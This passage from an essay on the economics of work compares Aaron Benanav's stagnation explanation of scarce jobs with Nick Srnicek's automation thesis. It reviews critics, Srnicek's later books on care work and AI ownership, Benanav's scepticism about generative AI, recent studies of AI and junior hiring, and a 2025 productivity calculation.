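Benanav answers a similar objection in Benanav and Finn's interview *Automation Isn't the Cause of Unemployment*. He says that averages over long periods hide a decline from one decade to the next, and that growth since 2000 has been slower than before the postwar boom. Both his claim and Ackerman's can be true. Ackerman's countries have 5.6 billion people, so his average must include the rapid growth of China and India. Ackerman also accepts that the richest countries have grown unusually slowly since the financial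 crisis. Stagnation therefore describes rich countries better than the world as a whole. This is awkward for Benanav, who had criticised economists for explaining low demand for labour only in rich countries.

In *We're All Stagnationists Now*, Benanav (2023) replied to Ackerman that a shrinking sector can have too much capacity and too little investment for decades, as farming does. Service firms did benefit from cheaper goods, he argued, but they had few ways of turning the savings into higher productivity. He also revised the theory, suggesting that overcapacity might explain why profits first fell, but that the movement of workers into services had since kept growth slow. Productivity in services rises by about 1 per cent a year or less, compared with 2 per cent or more in industry.

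The revised account is easier to defend than the claim that overcapacity has held back the whole economy for fifty years, but it makes a shortage of jobs harder to explain. By Benanav's own identity, when productivity grows slowly, extra output requires more workers. If French service output had grown by 1.2 per cent a year, like the economy as a whole, service employment would have risen by 0.6 per cent a year, given productivity growth of 0.6 per cent. Balakrishnan had already made this point, arguing that the job market is unlikely to collapse because services are so resistant to automation. The revision also gives technology a larger role, since growth stays slow only as long as machines don't raise productivity in services.

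Governments may be partly responsible for the slowdown. The 2020 book draws heavily on the essays but adds a critique of Keynesian policy, in which governments spend more to revive a weak economy. Benanav argued that governments had taken on debt for this purpose since the 1970s without restoring growth. In *From Keynes to the Keynesians*, another contribution to the Verso roundtable, Tim Barker (2020) replied that since the 1980s governments had often cut spending and relied instead on central banks, whose cheap money went largely into finance and property. Rising debt also didn't prove that governments were spending generously. Greece's debt peaked relative to its economy in 2018 because austerity had shrunk the economy.

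Benanav told Finn that spending can slow the decline but has not reversed it anywhere. His best example is China, where growth slowed despite heavy spending, though growth tends to slow in any country that is catching up with richer ones. If Barker is right, jobs are scarce partly because governments chose austerity, which is close to what Mishel and Bivens argued about the United States. Brent Toye, in Socialist Project's *Post-Capitalist Futures?*, adds that governments deregulated finance, which may have drawn investment away from industry. Benanav treats the growth of finance as a result of stagnation.

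### The supply of labour and the quality of work

Whether jobs are scarce also depends on how many people want them. If employment falls by 1 per cent and the workforce by 2 per cent, employers run short of staff. Balakrishnan accused Benanav of neglecting the size of the workforce. The world's workforce grew by about 75 per cent between 1980 and 2018, an increase of more than 1.5 billion people. Benanav gives the figure but makes little use of it in his argument. In rich countries, that growth is ending.

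In passages new to the book, Benanav predicted that unemployment from the 2020 pandemic recession would gradually turn into underemployment and greater inequality. By the end of 2021, American employers could not find enough workers, and Balakrishnan noted that pay was rising even for the lowest-paid workers. This was the opposite of what Benanav had predicted, though a labor shortage while an economy reopens may not last. Benanav later listed slow population growth and the end of women's mass entry into paid work among the reasons for slow economic growth in his reply to Ackerman, but an economy that slows because it is running out of new workers does not necessarily have too few jobs.

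Balakrishnan also found it evasive of Benanav to turn to underemployment, which is hard to measure, when unemployment was falling. Benanav's identity counts workers, so two part-time jobs replacing one full-time job look like an improvement. Balakrishnan suggested counting hours instead. Benanav had defended his approach in the *Notes from Below* interview, saying that the unemployment rate leaves out people who take a bad job because they cannot afford to wait. He looked instead at stagnant wages, labour's falling share of income, rising inequality and the spread of bad jobs. These trends are consistent with low demand for labour, but Benanav blames cuts to the welfare state as well as stagnation.

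Technology can also weaken workers without replacing them. In *There is power in the movement*, his contribution to the Verso roundtable, Craig Gent (2020) criticised Benanav for leaving out what people do at work. Gent had studied warehouses and other logistics workplaces that use software to direct and monitor staff. The software made it hard for workers to talk to one another, and it hid managers' decisions behind what everyone called "the system". Both effects make it harder to organise a union. A job can get worse in this way while output, productivity and the number of workers stay the same.

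## Srnicek's later work and the evidence from AI, 2017 to 2026

Srnicek was using a theory of stagnation before Benanav published his essays. The first chapter of *Platform Capitalism* (2017), his book about companies such as Google, Amazon and Uber, is called "The Long Downturn", Brenner's name for the slowdown since the early 1970s. He argued that as manufacturing became less profitable, capitalism turned to data as a new source of growth. Srnicek used this history mainly to explain the rise of the technology companies, while Benanav later used much the same history to explain why jobs were scarce.

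In an interview with Butler a year later, Srnicek said that "global capitalism is heading into a low-growth trajectory". Asked about Brexit, he said that lower immigration might push British firms to replace missing workers with robots, but that poor profits and uncertainty would probably stop them from investing at all. In 2015 he had treated slow growth mainly as a reason why displaced workers would not find new jobs, but he now also saw it as a reason why firms would not replace workers with machines.

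Srnicek kept the forecast, though. He expected automation to hit countries like Nigeria harder than Britain, because the jobs rich countries had moved abroad were often repetitive and easy to automate. He also thought any rise in British productivity would put people out of work, but that follows only if output does not rise too.

Srnicek was more self-critical about ownership. He called it "absolutely crucial" and said he and Williams had never discussed it while writing *Inventing the Future*. He praised Sweden's Meidner Plan and similar schemes of the 1970s for trying to give workers control over large parts of the economy. Benanav soon used the same plan to argue that a basic income was not enough. Srnicek also predicted that a few companies would own AI and rent it to everyone else. As one remedy, he suggested public ownership of data such as health records, with a company like Google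 contracted to turn the data into useful software.

When Benanav's book came out in 2020, Srnicek endorsed it as "an important intervention into current discussions around technology and work". The cover endorsement does not mention the dispute over what makes jobs scarce, and it is not a retraction. Srnicek appears never to have published a direct reply to Benanav. He puts less weight on the forecast in his later books and interviews, but he has not presented this as a concession.

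### Housework and care

In *After Work* (2023), Srnicek and Helen Hester took up the unpaid work that the 2015 book had left out. They left open whether machine learning would eliminate large numbers of jobs. In *Why we must abolish all work to truly be free*, they wrote that "whatever the veracity of these predictions", people were right to worry about a lack of good jobs. Their main objection to wage labour was that workers must obey a boss during the day and must find one to survive. Both complaints would hold even if machines never replaced any workers, so this case for post-work politics does not depend on the forecast of job losses.

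Hester and Srnicek also described the future of work as "not coding but caring". Health, education, food service and similar work employed about a quarter or more of workers in the G7 countries, close to the 30 per cent of American workers employed in manufacturing at its peak in the 1960s. In Britain, they expected well over half of net job growth between 2017 and 2027 to come from sectors such as health care, cleaning and education. In 2015 Srnicek and Williams had expected the next wave of automation to reach low-paid service jobs, but Hester and Srnicek expected those jobs to multiply, partly because productivity is hard to raise in much care work. Benanav explains the growth of service employment in much the same way.

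Household machines had a poor record of saving time. Full-time housewives in the United States spent 52 hours a week on housework in 1924 and 55 in the 1960s, according to a review of *After Work* in Boston Review. Like the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan, Hester and Srnicek blame rising standards.

Hester and Srnicek therefore wanted people to automate more and to lower some standards, for instance by giving up ironing. They thought squeamish outsiders had exaggerated how hard care is to automate. Paid carers often named parts of their job that a machine could usefully do, and pensioners were more open to care robots than other groups. Shared kitchens, like the public canteens Britain ran during the Second World War, could save more time.

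The *Boston Review* critic objected that technology also takes choices away, since people in a city built for cars may be unable to walk to work. Some people would refuse their share of the remaining care work, and Hester and Srnicek do not explain how a free society would make them do it. They answer the feminist objection to *Inventing the Future* better than they answer this problem.

### Who controls AI

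Srnicek shifted his focus from work to power in *Silicon Empires* (2026). According to Čerkez's summary in *AI interregnum*, the book divides the AI industry into four layers: chips, data centres, models and applications. Dozens of organisations make models, but Nvidia holds up to 92 per cent of the market for the graphics chips that run them, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold about 64 per cent of cloud computing. The same three companies supplied two-thirds of the 27 billion dollars invested in AI in 2023. A start-up with a popular application may still depend on one of them for funding and cloud computing.

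Srnicek also contrasts the United States, which concentrates on inventing the best models, with China, which concentrates on getting AI into many industries. Following the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, he thinks China's approach may win in the long run. His argument is about national power, but it also matters for jobs, because even an excellent model cannot replace many workers if few firms use it.

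Srnicek applied this reasoning to employment in a 2026 interview, The Blockchain Socialist's *AI, Empire, and the Left's Missing Voice w/ Nick Srnicek*. He called AI "a transformative technology" and said that it had completely changed how programmers worked within a few months. But he thought people who feared that AI would soon create a permanent underclass were wrong about the speed, because the technology would take longer to spread through the rest of the economy.

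Srnicek expected the next conflict to be over surveillance at work. Meta had reportedly begun to record its employees' keystrokes, mouse movements and gaze, the kind of data a company needs to train an AI agent to do their jobs. The host of Extrapolate's *AI, Capitalism and the Future of Work* summarised Srnicek's forecast as an increase in surveillance and insecure work, without total job loss. Gent had criticised Benanav for neglecting this side of technology, and Srnicek now made it central.

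As in 2015, Srnicek wanted people to work less and to have the means to live without a job. He complained that the debate about AI was mostly about which jobs would remain, and that hardly anyone asked whether people should need jobs. But he was now more cautious about how quickly machines would make his goal possible, and more worried about who would own them.

### Benanav on generative AI

Benanav has been much more sceptical of the technology. In *Aaron Benanav*, an interview about ChatGPT and work, Horgan asked him why AI would not end work as people knew it. He replied that language models were "fluent in bullshit". He said they predicted the next word but could not handle mathematics or logic, and he saw no way for the existing technology to overcome this.

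Those remarks are out of date. By 2025 developers were training models to solve mathematical and logical problems through long chains of reasoning, as Leif Weatherby describes in *Automate the C-Suite*, published in The Ideas Letter. By late 2026 AI systems had proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and computers had checked the proofs. Benanav wrote in *A Real Political Economy of Technology*, also in The Ideas Letter, that companies kept announcing AI agents, which plan and carry out complex tasks, without delivering them. Agents now often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more.

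His economic argument has held up better. He told Horgan that American manufacturing productivity did not grow at all in the 2010s, while Silicon Valley was promising an age of robots. Small manufacturers hardly used robots because reprogramming them for every new order cost too much. His 2019 essays relied far more on such statistics than on claims about what machines would never do, so better language models do not refute them.

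AI could undermine Benanav's explanation of why growth stays slow, which depends on productivity rising slowly in services. Much service work consists of writing, calculating and answering questions, and language models do all three. Benanav acknowledged that enthusiasts expected AI to lift rich countries out of stagnation in this way, but replied that the gains had been hard to demonstrate outside narrow uses. He thought renewable energy was more likely to be a technological revolution, because the cost of solar power and batteries had fallen quickly while AI used enormous amounts of energy. Čerkez reports that AI companies keep cutting their prices, but Srnicek pointed out that investors had been subsidising those prices and that some were already rising.

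Benanav (2025) argued in *Is the AI Bubble About to Burst?* that AI would make work worse without transforming the economy. Weatherby quotes him as expecting "deskilling and surveillance". This is close to what Srnicek predicts for most workers, although the two disagree about how important the technology is.

Benanav and Srnicek have also moved closer on basic income. Benanav told Horgan that either a basic income or much stronger unemployment benefits, combined with stronger unions, would let workers refuse bad jobs and improve the rest. Srnicek and Williams had defended a basic income for the same reason. Benanav's larger proposal is that elected boards decide which investments go ahead, which would address the problem of ownership that Srnicek said he had neglected.

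### Beginners and experienced workers

The best evidence that AI is already reducing employment is about young people. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used records from the payroll company ADP to compare workers of different ages in occupations with more and less exposure to AI, meaning the share of tasks AI could do or help with. Brynjolfsson, quoted by Slashdot, said recruitment for junior roles in exposed sectors had fallen by roughly 16 per cent. Employment grew where people used AI to extend their skills. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* reports that exposure made little difference among older workers.

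The contrast between age groups is suggestive, because a slump in the exposed industries should have hurt experienced workers too. But firms that want to save money often stop hiring before they dismiss anyone, so an ordinary slowdown also hurts beginners first. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues found much smaller effects on pay than on employment. Falling pay would have been a clearer sign of the bad jobs that both Srnicek and Benanav predicted.

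Other studies disagree about whether AI is responsible. Eckhardt and Goldschlag used the Current Population Survey, the household survey behind the official American unemployment rate, and found that unemployment rose less in the more exposed occupations. This result was broadly the same across several measures of exposure. The survey is much smaller than the ADP records, so they could not divide workers as finely by age. It also classifies unemployed people by the occupation of their last job, which leaves out graduates who have never had one. Both studies could therefore be right if experienced programmers kept their jobs while new ones failed to find any.

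Iscenko and Millet found that job advertisements had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI, but the fall began in 2022. ChatGPT came out only at the end of that year, so something else must have started the decline. Higher interest rates and a correction after the pandemic hiring boom are obvious candidates.

Unemployment among recent American graduates reached 5.6 per cent in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points. SIEPR, an economic research institute at Stanford, said AI may be partly to blame. Personnel managers reported that firms were merging roles and avoiding new hires where AI could do many of the tasks. Will Raderman of the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, replied that graduates' prospects had been getting worse since the 2010s, long before generative AI.

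A European Central Bank study of 5,000 eurozone firms found that those using AI were 4 per cent more likely to hire, according to The Spectator's *The surprising truth about AI and jobs* (2026). Growing firms may be quicker to buy new technology. Firms using AI may also be taking customers from competitors that then shed workers, as Benanav thought German and Japanese firms had done with robots. Comparing individual firms therefore cannot show what happens to total employment.

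Srnicek and Williams emphasised that the new wave of automation would reach low-paid service work, but so far the people struggling are mostly graduates looking for office jobs. They were still closer to the truth than Autor or Benanav in saying that machine learning would take over non-routine work.

### The growth identity in 2025

Fortune (2026) reports that the Labor Department cut its count of jobs added in the United States in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000. The economy had added 1.46 million in 2024. American employers have almost 160 million people on their payrolls, so employment growth fell from about 0.9 per cent in 2024 to 0.1 per cent in 2025, while output kept growing at a healthy pace.

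Brynjolfsson estimated that productivity rose by about 2.7 per cent in 2025, nearly double its recent average of 1.4 per cent, and took this as a sign that AI was starting to pay off, as Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reported. If average working hours held steady, Benanav's identity gives:

output growth = 0.1% + 2.7% = 2.8%

French manufacturing had the same productivity growth between 2001 and 2017, but lost jobs because its output grew slowly. In the United States, employment stalled although output grew about three times as fast. If output had grown by 2.8 per cent and productivity by its usual 1.4 per cent, employers would have needed about 2.2 million more workers.

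On these numbers 2025 looks more like Srnicek's theory than Benanav's, because employment stalled while productivity sped up and output kept growing.

But any error in the job count would change the productivity figure. Removing 403,000 jobs from the 2025 total would alone add about a quarter of a percentage point to productivity growth. Brynjolfsson's estimate was also early, and a downward revision to output would lower it.

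Immigration policy may explain part of the rise. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* points out that tighter rules removed many workers from farming and construction, where output per worker is low. Suppose 90 office workers each produce $100 of output an hour and 10 farm workers each produce $50. The average is $95. If five farm workers leave, the average rises to about $97, although nobody has become more productive and total output falls. A decline in temporary work had a similar effect on the American average.

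Lower immigration also means fewer people looking for jobs. Slow employment growth would then reflect a shortage of workers, which neither Srnicek nor Benanav predicted. Wages could help distinguish the explanations, since employers who are short of staff have to raise pay, while workers who compete with machines or face weak demand lose bargaining power.

It is also unclear whether people used AI enough in 2025 to produce such a jump. *The Economist* cites an estimate that 41 per cent of American workers used generative AI at work in late 2025. If they used it for a tenth of their hours, and it raised their output in those hours by 20 per cent, the gain for the whole economy would be:

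0.41 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.8%

The first of these numbers is an estimate, and the other two are illustrative. The gain would also have built up over about three years, so AI would explain only a small part of the extra 1.3 points of growth in 2025. Agents that work for hours without supervision could raise the second number quickly, so evidence from 2025 may be a poor guide to later years.

Economists have mostly found productivity gains from AI in small studies. Imas's *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* finds gains in studies of particular tasks but no clear sign of them in national data. Researchers in such studies often train the participants and tell them to use the tool, whereas ordinary employees may not know how. The US Congressional Budget Office, which makes forecasts for Congress, expected AI to add just 0.1 percentage points a year to the part of growth that extra workers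 and equipment do not explain. In May 2026, three months after Brynjolfsson's announcement, Bove's *Employees using AI are working faster, but the economy isn't more efficient* (2026) compared the situation to the 1980s, when the economist Robert Solow joked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics.

Srnicek and Williams expected digital investment to raise productivity by 2030. If American productivity keeps growing at well over 2 per cent a year, with the largest gains in the industries that use AI most, they will have been right that the gains were delayed. For their automation thesis to hold, hours of work would also have to fall in those industries without rising as much elsewhere. If productivity growth drops back to its old rate and jobs remain scarce because output is growing slowly, Benanav will have the better explanation.
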